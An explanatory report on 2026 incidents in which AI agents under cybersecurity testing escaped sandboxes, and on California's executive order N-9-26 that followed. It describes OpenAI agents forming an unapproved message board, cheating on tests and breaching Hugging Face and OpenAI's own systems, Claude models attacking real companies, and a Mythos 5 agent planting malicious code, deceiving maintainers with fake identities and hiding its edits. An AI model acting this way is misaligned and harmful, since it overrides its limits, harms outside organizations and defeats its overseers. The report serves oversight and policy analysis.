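# The AI hacking incidents behind Newsom's September 2026 AI safety order

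## What did Newsom order in September 2026?

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26*, on the safety of the most capable AI models, on 18 September 2026. It requires a state agency to put two new AI auditing laws into effect sooner than the laws themselves require, and to advise the governor within two months on four further changes to state law. Headlines focused on one of the four, a "kill switch" for shutting a model down in an emergency.

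Newsom signed the order after a summer in which AI models broke into real companies' computer systems while being tested. The best-known case is the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. The hack was carried out by AI agents that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing in its own research environment. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, tied the order to such incidents at OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, and to growing public alarm about what AI might do.

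An executive order is a governor's instruction to the state's own administration. Newsom can use one to tell an agency what to write and by when. He would ordinarily need a statute, which only the Legislature can pass, to place a new duty on a private company. Some of the press coverage was unclear about this.

### Models, agents and practice targets

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, trained with a very large amount of computing power. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the July hack, was a frontier model. The other was a research prototype of similar size that OpenAI never intended to release.

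An AI agent is a model with a task and a set of tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a program for installing software. Unlike a chatbot, which returns an answer and then waits, an agent tries something, reads the result and tries something else, sometimes for days, without a person approving each step.

Developers need a safe place for AI agents to act, so they run them in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to have no connection to other systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the model's actions and limit what those actions can affect. The limits varied by task. For some tasks, OpenAI switched off internet access, but the agents still needed to install ordinary software, so the company let them reach an internal service that supplied it.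 A completely sealed computer would be safe but of little use for realistic work, so developers allow some controlled openings, which they then have to guard.

A cybersecurity evaluation tests how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. The one at the center of the July events is ExploitGym, designed by researchers at several American universities and the Max Planck Institute. Willison (2026), a software developer who followed the incident on his blog, describes it as a measure of whether a model can turn a reported vulnerability into a working exploit, which is an attack that uses the weakness. To prove it succeeded, the model must retrieve a "flag", a hidden piece of data that it can normally get only by breaking into the practice target. According to OpenAI, there were 198 tasks out of 898 on which none of its models had ever produced a correct answer before the incident,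 and some tasks may have no known solution.

AI developers teach their models to attack computer systems, or at least reward them for doing so in tests, because they believe they have to know what a model can do before they let the public use it. OpenAI gave this as the purpose of the tests in its technical report of 26 August, explaining that it measures a model's abilities first and then designs safeguards to match. In its first public statement on the hack, OpenAI (2026) also argued that models with these skills should help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do.

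OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards for the same reason. A model sold to the public comes with classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests, and its developer has trained it to refuse some kinds of work. Both would distort the measurement, because a model that declines to attack the target scores badly however skilled it is. OpenAI therefore left out the classifiers and used models that were readier than usual to attempt an attack. This is a defensible way to find the upper limit of a model's ability, but it means the developer runs its strongest models with the fewest restraints while asking them to break into something. Containment then depends almost entirely on the sandbox and the people watching it.

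### Two deadlines brought forward

The operative part of the order is three numbered paragraphs that take up about a page. All three assign work to the Government Operations Agency, the state agency that includes California's Department of Technology.

| Paragraph | Task for the Government Operations Agency | Deadline in the statute | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publish the requirements, procedures and criteria for independent verification organizations | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
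| 2 | Set up the state registry of AI auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| 3 | Recommend changes to state AI safety law | None | 16 November 2026 |

Paragraph 1 concerns SB 813, a law that Newsom had signed nine days earlier. Under that law, an independent verification organization is an auditor that the state has recognized as expert in assessing the risks of AI models. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the statute, the agency must decide several things before it can recognize any auditor, including what applicants must submit, how it will judge their technical competence and conflicts of interest, and on what grounds it may suspend or remove a verifier. Newsom shortened the deadline for this work by eight months.

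By the May date, the agency must publish the terms on which organizations may apply, but the order sets no deadline for approving the first organization.

Paragraph 2 concerns AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day as SB 813. The bill creates a public register of the people and firms that audit AI systems for compliance with state law. The order brings the agency's part of the work forward by thirteen months, more than it does for SB 813. It doesn't change the date from which the law forbids unregistered auditors to offer or carry out such audits, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives as 1 January 2029.

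### The four proposals

In paragraph 3, the part that made news, Newsom directs the agency to send him recommendations by 16 November 2026, 59 days after the signing. The agency must consult the Governor's Office of Emergency Services and national experts. The recommendations are to address the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of amendments to existing law, so the agency is free to report that a proposal would not work. It may also add its own proposals, since the four in the text are a minimum.

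The first proposal would require every large frontier developer to host a designated independent verification organization, which would work on site and carry out periodic audits and evaluations. "Large frontier developer" is a term from SB 53, the 2025 law that set California's basic safety rules for frontier models. It covers the companies that face the law's strictest duties because of the models they train and the revenue they earn. An on-site auditor could in principle watch a test as it runs, rather than rely on what the company chose to write down afterwards. How much the auditor would actually see would depend on the access the new law gave it, and the text does not specify that access.

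The second proposal concerns the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that California already requires frontier companies to write and file. Newsom wants to know whether the law should also require independent verification of these documents, against standards that an independent verification organization has found adequate. The wording leaves open who would do the checking, and whether the checker would only read the documents or also test whether the company does what it promised in them, which is far more demanding.

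The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), the press release for the order, describes this item inconsistently. Near the top, it mentions a proposal for independent third parties to *write* frontier companies' safety plans. The order contains no such proposal, and it would be a strange one, because a verifier that had drafted a company's plan would later have to judge its own work. Further down, the release lists the four items much as they appear in the order. Five days later, when the governor's office named four outside advisers, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) described the third parties as verifying the frameworks instead.

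The third item, a single sentence, directs the agency to consider requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an independent verification organization confirming on an ongoing basis that it works. The order does not define "kill switch" or specify who would decide to use it or how fast it would have to act. A switch might end one test run, stop every copy of a model in use, or also lock away the stored model so that nobody can restart it, and each would require different engineering. Repeated verification is sensible, because a shutdown procedure that passes inspection may fail after the company rebuilds its systems. Kuang notes that Newsom had vetoed a bill with a kill switch requirement two years earlier.

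The fourth proposal is the most directly tied to the hacks. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Newsom asks for a new definition that would include a range of loss-of-control incidents, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer does not stop it in time. The new definition would have to cover the incidents that large developers had recently reported. The drafters evidently doubted that the existing definition covered them.

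All these proposals except the fourth depend on independent verification organizations, and California had not yet designated any in September 2026. Most of the order's third paragraph therefore depends on its first. Even if the Legislature had adopted the kill switch proposal as written that autumn, there would have been no designated body to verify the switch.

### No new duty for any AI company

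The order instructs only the state government. It names no developer, sets no penalty, and leaves companies' existing obligations unchanged, so a company that repeated OpenAI's July test would have had the same duties under California law on 19 September as on 17 September. A closing clause, common in such orders, says the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so an outsider could not use it to sue the state if the agency missed its deadline.

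The two laws that the order speeds up do not change this either. SB 813 expressly does not require anyone who develops or operates an AI model to hire a verification organization. After May 2027, these organizations will be able to apply for state recognition, and companies may choose to hire them.

A kill switch would become compulsory only if the agency recommended it, the Legislature passed a bill requiring it, and the governor signed the bill. This might happen quickly. According to Kuang, the recommendations could be the basis for a special legislative session, an idea Newsom had raised the day before he signed the order.

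Some headlines and summaries on 18 September could easily have misled readers about the order. The Fox Business headline, *Newsom advances AI 'kill switch' mandate under new California executive order* (Cirrone, 2026), suggested that the governor had already mandated a kill switch or was about to. The summary beneath it was more exact and called the switch "proposed". The CalMatters summary line was less misleading, but it said Newsom had ordered agencies to develop safety regulations, whereas Kuang's article correctly describes recommendations for changes in state law.

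Other outlets described the order accurately from the start. CBS News wrote in its summary for *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) that the order "does not require a shutoff yet". CNN used the word "consider" in its headline, *Newsom signs executive order to consider AI regulation* (Wright, 2026).

The governor's office is partly responsible for the confusion about the kill switch. The headline of its release said the order would "advance the creation of an AI kill switch", which is accurate but easy to misread as saying that the order creates one. The body of the release lists the switch among "proposals under consideration", and the 23 September announcement calls it "potential".

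### Timeline, July to September 2026

The July dates for events inside OpenAI and Hugging Face follow the technical report by OpenAI.

- 8 July: OpenAI agents under test get past the controls on their sandbox and reach the public internet.
- 11–13 July: The agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without yet knowing which AI model was behind it.
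- 19 July: OpenAI's security monitoring detects suspicious activity on the company's own systems.
- 20 July: OpenAI connects the activity to the intrusion at Hugging Face and informs the company.
- 21 July: OpenAI states publicly that its models were responsible.
- 27 July: Hugging Face publishes a much fuller account, as Willison records.
- 26 August: OpenAI releases its technical report.
- 26 August: An outside inquiry into the agents' conduct appears, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).
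- Early September: Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigns and publicly accuses AI companies of acting irresponsibly.
- 9 September: Newsom signs SB 813 and AB 1405.
- By 12 September: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower development of AI.
- 17 September: Newsom raises the possibility of a special legislative session on AI.
- 18 September: Newsom signs Executive Order N-9-26.

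## What happened in the Hugging Face hack?

Between 8 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandbox and broke into the production systems that run Hugging Face's public service. Besides public models and datasets, Hugging Face stores private material for some users, and part of this appeared to concern the test the agents were taking. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, but OpenAI did not realize until 20 July that the agents were its own.

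### The test and the two models

The agents were working on ExploitGym, the cybersecurity evaluation built around hidden flags. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them that week, according to METR, an AI evaluation group that investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. Each was instructed to attack one practice target through one specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail.

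About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on OpenAI's research prototype and about 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the prototype to be persistent and to work well with other agents, and only a few OpenAI employees used it. Training began on 11 June, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

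GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller part. Its agents joined in on the message board, repeated one of the prototype's break-ins on a different Hugging Face server, and copied some rows of a private dataset into a public one. One agent tried to get further into Hugging Face's systems but was denied access.

Besides the classifiers, OpenAI had left out the standing instructions that it gives its public products. In later experiments, which OpenAI describes as preliminary, the ordinary ChatGPT software and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to break into outside infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. The results suggest that a customer's copy of GPT-5.6 Sol would have been much less likely to behave this way.

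### Warnings from April to early July

The trouble started almost three months before the hack. Most of the early incidents happened while OpenAI was training models rather than testing them. The earliest record in OpenAI's technical report is from 20 April, when agents first saved a file on the internal service that supplied them with software. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online documents the agent could not open. The agent tried to reach the internet through the service and failed. Four days later another agent, which was also missing a file, left a note on the service asking whether any other agent had it. More agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board that OpenAI had neither planned nor approved.

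By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet from environments where OpenAI had switched off access. They also first contacted Hugging Face that month. On 13 May an agent looking for a missing file used another person's Hugging Face account to search for it, and on 26 May others used several more accounts and set up a small program on the site. OpenAI found no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack. On 16 September, Reuters reported that researchers who had reviewed the agents' activity said they had also probed the site for weaknesses in May (CNA, *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, 2026). The probing was the more serious part of the news, since OpenAI had already described the use of other people's accounts in August.

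OpenAI staff saw signs of this on three occasions before the hack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

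The third occasion, late on 4 July, was more obvious because the agents' traffic overwhelmed the service and took it down. Responders investigating the next day discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the service. The agents had held that control since 26 June. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and told the vendor about the flaw. It restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

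The rebuild also erased the message board as a side effect. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know the board existed or understand what it meant that agents were communicating. This is hard to reconcile with the alert of 27 June, when OpenAI's own responders identified the board. Most likely, the information never reached the people who decided to restart the tests. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

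### The attack, day by day

On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task set up a new message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found it and exchanged over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Some became coordinators, and one gave the others hundreds of assignments.

Hugging Face became a target gradually. For the first day and a half, the agents mostly traded ideas about their tests, including ways to cheat on them. On the morning of 10 July, one agent obtained working login details for Hugging Face accounts and posted them on the board, and others spent the day trying to open private datasets. Early on 11 July, an agent got a Hugging Face server to return internal information. After a second agent repeated this and posted the method on the board, hundreds of agents stopped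 what they were doing and joined in.

At 16:07 UTC that afternoon, agents ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. METR estimates that about 60 percent of the traffic on the board at that point concerned the attack, and that roughly 700 agents took part. Less than 13 hours after the first command, the agents had administrator-level control over several groups of Hugging Face's servers.

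Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents. The daily figures below come from its technical timeline, as summarized in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's sandbox and setting up a base on another company's system |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Exploring |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Breaking in and spreading between servers |
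| 12 July | 3,892 | Moving through the internal network and toward the source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

The number of actions is a poor measure of how serious each day was. The agents took the most actions on 11 July, but they downloaded Hugging Face's source code in the first hour of 13 July, the day with the fewest actions of the five.

Part of the drop after 11 July happened because a large share of the agents' test runs ended at about the same time, around the start of 12 July, and not because of anyone's defenses. The runs that ended included those of all the main coordinators that METR had identified. METR does not know why they ended. OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack, so the runs did not end in response to it. The attack might well have gone further if they had continued.

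Hugging Face observed in its timeline that a human attacker could have found and used the same weaknesses, but more slowly (Willison, 2026, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*). The agents could try many routes at once and replace a failed one almost immediately. They also left the defenders a very large volume of evidence to interpret.

### What the agents reached

At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production servers and took full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's databases, cloud accounts, private network, code storage and internal messaging system, along with dozens of keys to other companies' services. On 13 July they altered one private code repository and proposed a change to Hugging Face's software, but the proposed change never went into use.

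The agents took much less customer data than their access allowed. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Hugging Face's summary of its findings. The agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or with CyberGym, a related cybersecurity test. The only customer records they read were technical data about search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes its published software as verified clean. A hidden change to a popular model or software package could have spread to many other organizations.

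The agents made some private data public. They copied an encrypted archive of CyberGym material to a public Hugging Face page, and GPT-5.6 Sol agents posted rows from a private dataset, apparently unencrypted, judging by OpenAI's description. They also downloaded a much larger private CyberGym file (731 megabytes) into OpenAI's research environment.

The attack also involved several other organizations. The agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it to break into Hugging Face. Modal said its own platform was not compromised. The agents also stored stolen data and tools in an account at a company that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". OpenAI found no sign of damage to that company's systems beyond the misuse of the account. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI linked four accounts on four services to the hack and said the agents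 had only read two of them. It added that agents had entered "a few accounts" during other evaluations.

The agents also attacked OpenAI. From 9 July they tried to plant a doctored copy of a test program where OpenAI's systems would pick it up, although OpenAI found no evidence that any system ran it. The most serious intrusion came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face shut the agents out. Agents gained administrator control of a group of servers in OpenAI's research environment and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. The secrets included credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

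On the same day, agents running on a third model regained administrator control of the software service by using material that earlier agents had left behind. This model was from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next planned release, and had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. A developer that shuts down a misbehaving model therefore also has to find whatever that model stored, because a later model may use it.

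OpenAI reports that none of this affected customer data or the working of its products.

### The damage

Most of the known harm to Hugging Face was the cost of cleaning up. The company closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the servers the agents had compromised, replaced stolen credentials and started replacing others as a precaution. It hired outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

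Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly one-third of its systems. That figure comes from a small AI news site and isn't in the company's July disclosure or OpenAI's technical report, so it is best treated as unconfirmed.

The hack did less damage than it could have. For about two and a half days, agents that nobody was directing had extensive access to Hugging Face, which much of the AI industry relies on. They used that access almost entirely to look for material about their test. A human intruder with the same access could have stolen customers' private models or tampered with public ones.

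### Who noticed, and how long containment took

Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in, when its security system, which uses AI models to sort through warning signs, connected several of them. On Thursday 16 July the company wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", but the agents had done most of their work over the preceding weekend. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

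Defenders needed more than one attempt to remove the agents. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, the agents rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed off one path. The last action in Hugging Face's reconstruction took place at 14:14 Universal Time on 13 July, about 58 hours after its server first leaked internal information.

Hugging Face wanted to use leading commercial AI models to analyze the attack, which the agents had carried out with their safeguards reduced. But the model providers' safeguards blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands, so it used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run on their own computers.

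OpenAI was much slower. On 17 July, after reading Hugging Face's disclosure, it contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's alarm went off at 12:03 Universal Time on 19 July, eleven and a half days after the agents reached the internet. The alert concerned the intrusion into OpenAI's research systems, and nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face.

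Responders discovered the connection almost by accident on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents had stored at Organization 1. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, and it replied that it had already canceled two of them because its attacker had stolen them. Its investigators had also come across the name of an OpenAI server. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) treats OpenAI learning of the breach a week after it happened as one of the main findings of the August report. Hugging Face had therefore ended the attack without help from OpenAI, the company responsible for it.

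OpenAI took hours to contain the immediate danger and ten days to contain the rest. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 on 19 July, five and a half hours after the alert. In those hours, the agents read the 956 secrets and created a new administrator account. Three minutes before the shutdown began, one agent finally solved a test challenge in the intended way.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI then blocked all runs of ExploitGym. It says it had shut down all work involving the prototype's model family by 23 July, but it also says it stopped all training and use of the prototype on 25 July. On 29 July it found one more version from the same family and shut that down too.

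### How the public account changed

When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, it could say only that the attacker had either removed the safeguards from a commercial model or used a freely available one. Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the breach as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. No one had yet suggested that there might be no human attacker.

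OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that one of its models had caused the breach, one day after it made the connection. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised OpenAI's cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes him as seeing "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

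Others in the industry wanted more detail. On 23 July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident, and the next day the company promised a technical report without giving a date, Fortune (2026) reported. At about the same time, Reuters reported that OpenAI had taken several days to link its agents to the attack, a delay that OpenAI's own report later confirmed. At the time, OpenAI replied that the Reuters story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify any, according to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*, a security vendor's summary.

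For most of the next month, Hugging Face, the victim, released more detail than OpenAI did. Hugging Face's technical timeline ran to 23 pages, and OpenAI published seven bullet points alongside it (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI first described the events of May and June in its Black Hat talk on 5 August and published the full technical report three weeks later.

| Subject | Early accounts, 16–21 July | Accounts by 26 August |
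|---|---|---|
| Main model | Unknown to Hugging Face; "pre-release" according to OpenAI | A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release |
| Attacker | An "autonomous agent framework" | About 700 agents coordinating on a message board |
| Beginning | July | First signs on 20 April; forbidden internet access by 26 May |
| Earlier warnings | None mentioned | Late May, 27 June and 5 July |
| Discovery by OpenAI | Its security team found the activity, on a date not given | An alert on 19 July, linked to Hugging Face on 20 July |
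| Spread through OpenAI's network | Part of the agents' route to the internet | Mostly a separate set of events, which continued until 19 July |

OpenAI called its first statement preliminary, and some of these changes are normal for an investigation that was still under way. The correction about the main model even helped OpenAI, since "pre-release" had implied that the public would soon be using it.

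The missing warnings are more serious. OpenAI staff had seen parts of the same behavior up to six weeks before the break-in, and had let the tests continue or restarted them. This was clear by late August, but the July statement had given the impression that the agents surprised OpenAI and that its security team then caught them. The people who wrote the statement may not have known about the earlier behavior. OpenAI now concedes that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

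Forlini notes that, after the August report, OpenAI still had not published the exact prompt it gave the agents, and that it did not answer her question about whether it had modified ExploitGym's standard wording.

Hugging Face concluded that the agents had attacked it to steal the test's solutions, but by the end of August METR had found that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

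### What OpenAI says it changed

OpenAI is the only source for its remedies, which METR's inquiry did not cover. The technical report and the accompanying post also mix finished work with plans. By 26 August, OpenAI said that it had done the following:

- Paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its newest models intended for release. Some work was resuming, but the largest planned run was still on hold.
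- Locked away the research prototype in encrypted storage.
- Barred its riskier test workloads from reaching the internet, either directly or through other internal systems, apart from a restricted service for tasks that need web content.
- Required automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning whenever a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, or more so, uses tools in reinforcement learning or in evaluations.
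- Connected the monitors to an alert system that can call in staff at any hour. If responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
- Reported the flaws in the software service to its vendor, and given Hugging Face access to OpenAI's models for cyber defense.

OpenAI was still working on other measures. It was building sandboxes with stronger isolation and using its own models to search its defenses for weaknesses. It was also developing a tool to halt evaluations across the company, and a way to end a run automatically if staff did not respond to an alert. New training would reward models for stopping or asking for help when a task is broken, and teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorized sources. OpenAI was also writing clearer rules for staff on which events they must escalate, who may stop a run and who may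 approve its restart.

OpenAI especially emphasizes the monitoring. It had used such monitors before the hack, but not on these evaluations. It now calculates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their written reasoning. But the test favors the current system, because OpenAI improved its monitoring methods while investigating this same hack.

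A faster alert alone would not have been enough. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in and led responders to the right evaluation and the message board, but they let the run continue because nothing required them to stop it. The 30-minute rule addresses that failure more directly than the monitors do, because responders now need a reason to let a suspicious run continue.

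## What happened in the incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta?

AI models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also broke into outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The earliest known case dates from January 2026, six months before the Hugging Face hack. All the break-ins that the three companies had confirmed by 18 September happened in tests run by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them. The UK government's testers reported a separate case, in which they had given the models internet access on purpose.

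The Irregular cases became known because of the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI's statement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July what it had found, and Irregular informed other developers within days.

### The tests at Irregular

Irregular's tests, like ExploitGym, were "capture the flag" exercises built around a hidden flag. The targets belonged to made-up companies. Anthropic told Claude, its family of AI models, that the environment was a simulation without internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew this was false, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's first public account.

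Anthropic attributed the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular. A person familiar with the matter, cited in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), similarly said that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on the testing procedures and safeguards, and had different ideas of how the tests would run.

Two other choices made the error more dangerous. Anthropic's instructions set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag, so Claude had no explicit order to leave a real company alone if it came across one. Irregular had also given some of its fictional companies names that real organizations were using. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all ran into this problem.

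Like OpenAI, Anthropic had left out its classifiers, but the models had still been through their usual safety training.

### How Anthropic found the break-ins

Anthropic began its search on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have had internet access. By 24 July it had found three incidents, involving six runs. It notified Irregular and the three affected organizations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

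Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate is low, but developers run so many of these tests that even a rare failure will eventually happen.

By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organizations. Neither had detected the intrusion, and they might never have learned of it without Anthropic's search.

The search also missed a fourth incident, the one from January, because the AI system Anthropic used to look through the records overlooked a set of runs that turned out to have internet access. Staff found these runs in August while gathering material for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records from testing and training and examined 9.2 million of them more closely. In its alignment assessment of 9 September, Anthropic disclosed the January incident and reported that the wider search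 had found nothing else as severe.

The delay was long partly because nobody was watching most of the tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring, but it concedes that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those in other companies' environments.

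### January: Claude Opus 4.6

The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its practice target unreachable, so the task became impossible. It recognized this and tried to end the test, but the command failed because of an error in Anthropic's software. It tried to give up seven more times.

Between these attempts, the model kept looking for a way to finish. It found the open connection, got into an outside organization's machine and gained administrator access with a password it had found. It collected more credentials, changed the system's settings and read personal information about one individual. The run ended only when the model used up its computing allowance.

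Anthropic discovered the break-in six to eight months later. It considers this the least worrying of its four cases, largely because the model had tried to stop. The failure of the stop command is a separate problem, since a working command might have prevented the break-in.

### Claude Opus 4.7 and the company with a familiar name

Claude Opus 4.7 did the most damage of the three models in the July disclosure. Its task was to find the name of someone who used a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 unsuccessful actions, it searched more widely and found a real company with almost the same name and an application on the public internet.

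The model recognized that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise. It downloaded all the users' email addresses, read private data including chat histories, and deleted a user account. It stopped when the company's system no longer responded. This happened in four runs of the same test, all against the same company, and these details come from the most aggressive run.

Anthropic's two accounts differ on the harm. In July the company wrote that the model had extracted credentials and accessed several hundred rows of production data, and called this the most serious impact it had found. It added only in September that the model had also changed and deleted records. That is considerably worse for the victim, which has to check and repair the altered data.

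The earliest of the three July cases dates to April, but Anthropic does not say which one. An April break-in would have gone undiscovered for 12 to 16 weeks.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the malicious package

Anthropic is most concerned about the conduct of Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model than Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository that Python programmers use to share and install code. The upload was intended to give the model access to the systems of the fictional company in its exercise once the company installed the package.

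Mythos 5 reached the real internet within about 30 actions but published the package only after about 1,400. It spent most of the time in between trying to register an account, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number it needed to register. Early on, it wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the internet it could see was simulated.

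PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. By then, 15 outside machines had installed and run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check them. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the company's live database. The model was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out.

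The package therefore did much less harm than it could have. An ordinary user who installed it during that hour would have run hostile code without such isolation. PyPI's scanners and the security companies' caution limited the damage, and Anthropic's own precautions played no part.

### The research model that stopped

The fourth Claude model was an internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5. It was working on its assigned target as intended until the test environment automatically shut the target down after 24 hours. The model then searched for the missing target and ended up on the real internet.

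It spent a long time testing whether this internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It then scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into a company's application, apparently believing that the application belonged to another participant in the exercise. It downloaded files and installed a program to control the system remotely. When it found a real company's name, it declared the system out of bounds and ended the attack.

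The model's written reasoning gives the date as June 2026. If that is right, Anthropic discovered the break-in between three and eight weeks later.

All four Claude models worked alone, whereas about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic found no attempt by any of the four to hide its actions. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, but by September it had concluded that the models' behavior was also misaligned.

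### The UK testers' case

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced AI models, had a different kind of incident. Its testers had deliberately given the models internet access so they could download tools and work as a real attacker would. The testers had also disabled the developers' classifiers, with the developers' permission.

The incident took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI began the test four days after OpenAI's disclosure and two days after Anthropic stopped its own cybersecurity evaluations. AISI acknowledges in its *Incident Report* that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

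AISI ran its exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the real internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. Unauthorized actions were far more frequent than in Anthropic's records, but the two rates are hard to compare because AISI had given every agent internet access and some of its instructions wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution.

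One Mythos 5 agent took the most serious actions. It tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code is public and open to contributions from anyone. It invented several identities, used them to press the project's volunteer maintainers to approve the code, and sent deceptive emails. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anthropic's finding that its models never concealed their actions applies only to the four Irregular cases. The company has said it will assess the AISI case separately.

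A maintainer refused the code. One wary member of the public ran it in an isolated environment, which the agent could briefly access, according to a diagram from AISI's technical paper that Willison reproduces. AISI found no real-world harm, though it notes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

AISI had told the agents which simulated networks they could attack and had named several systems as off limits, but it had not told them what they were allowed to do on the open internet. In its post on outside tests of its models, OpenAI (2026) says that GPT-5.6 Sol used an access key that another developer's agent had left in public view. The model also set up an internet-accessible server containing attack code, but the setup did not work.

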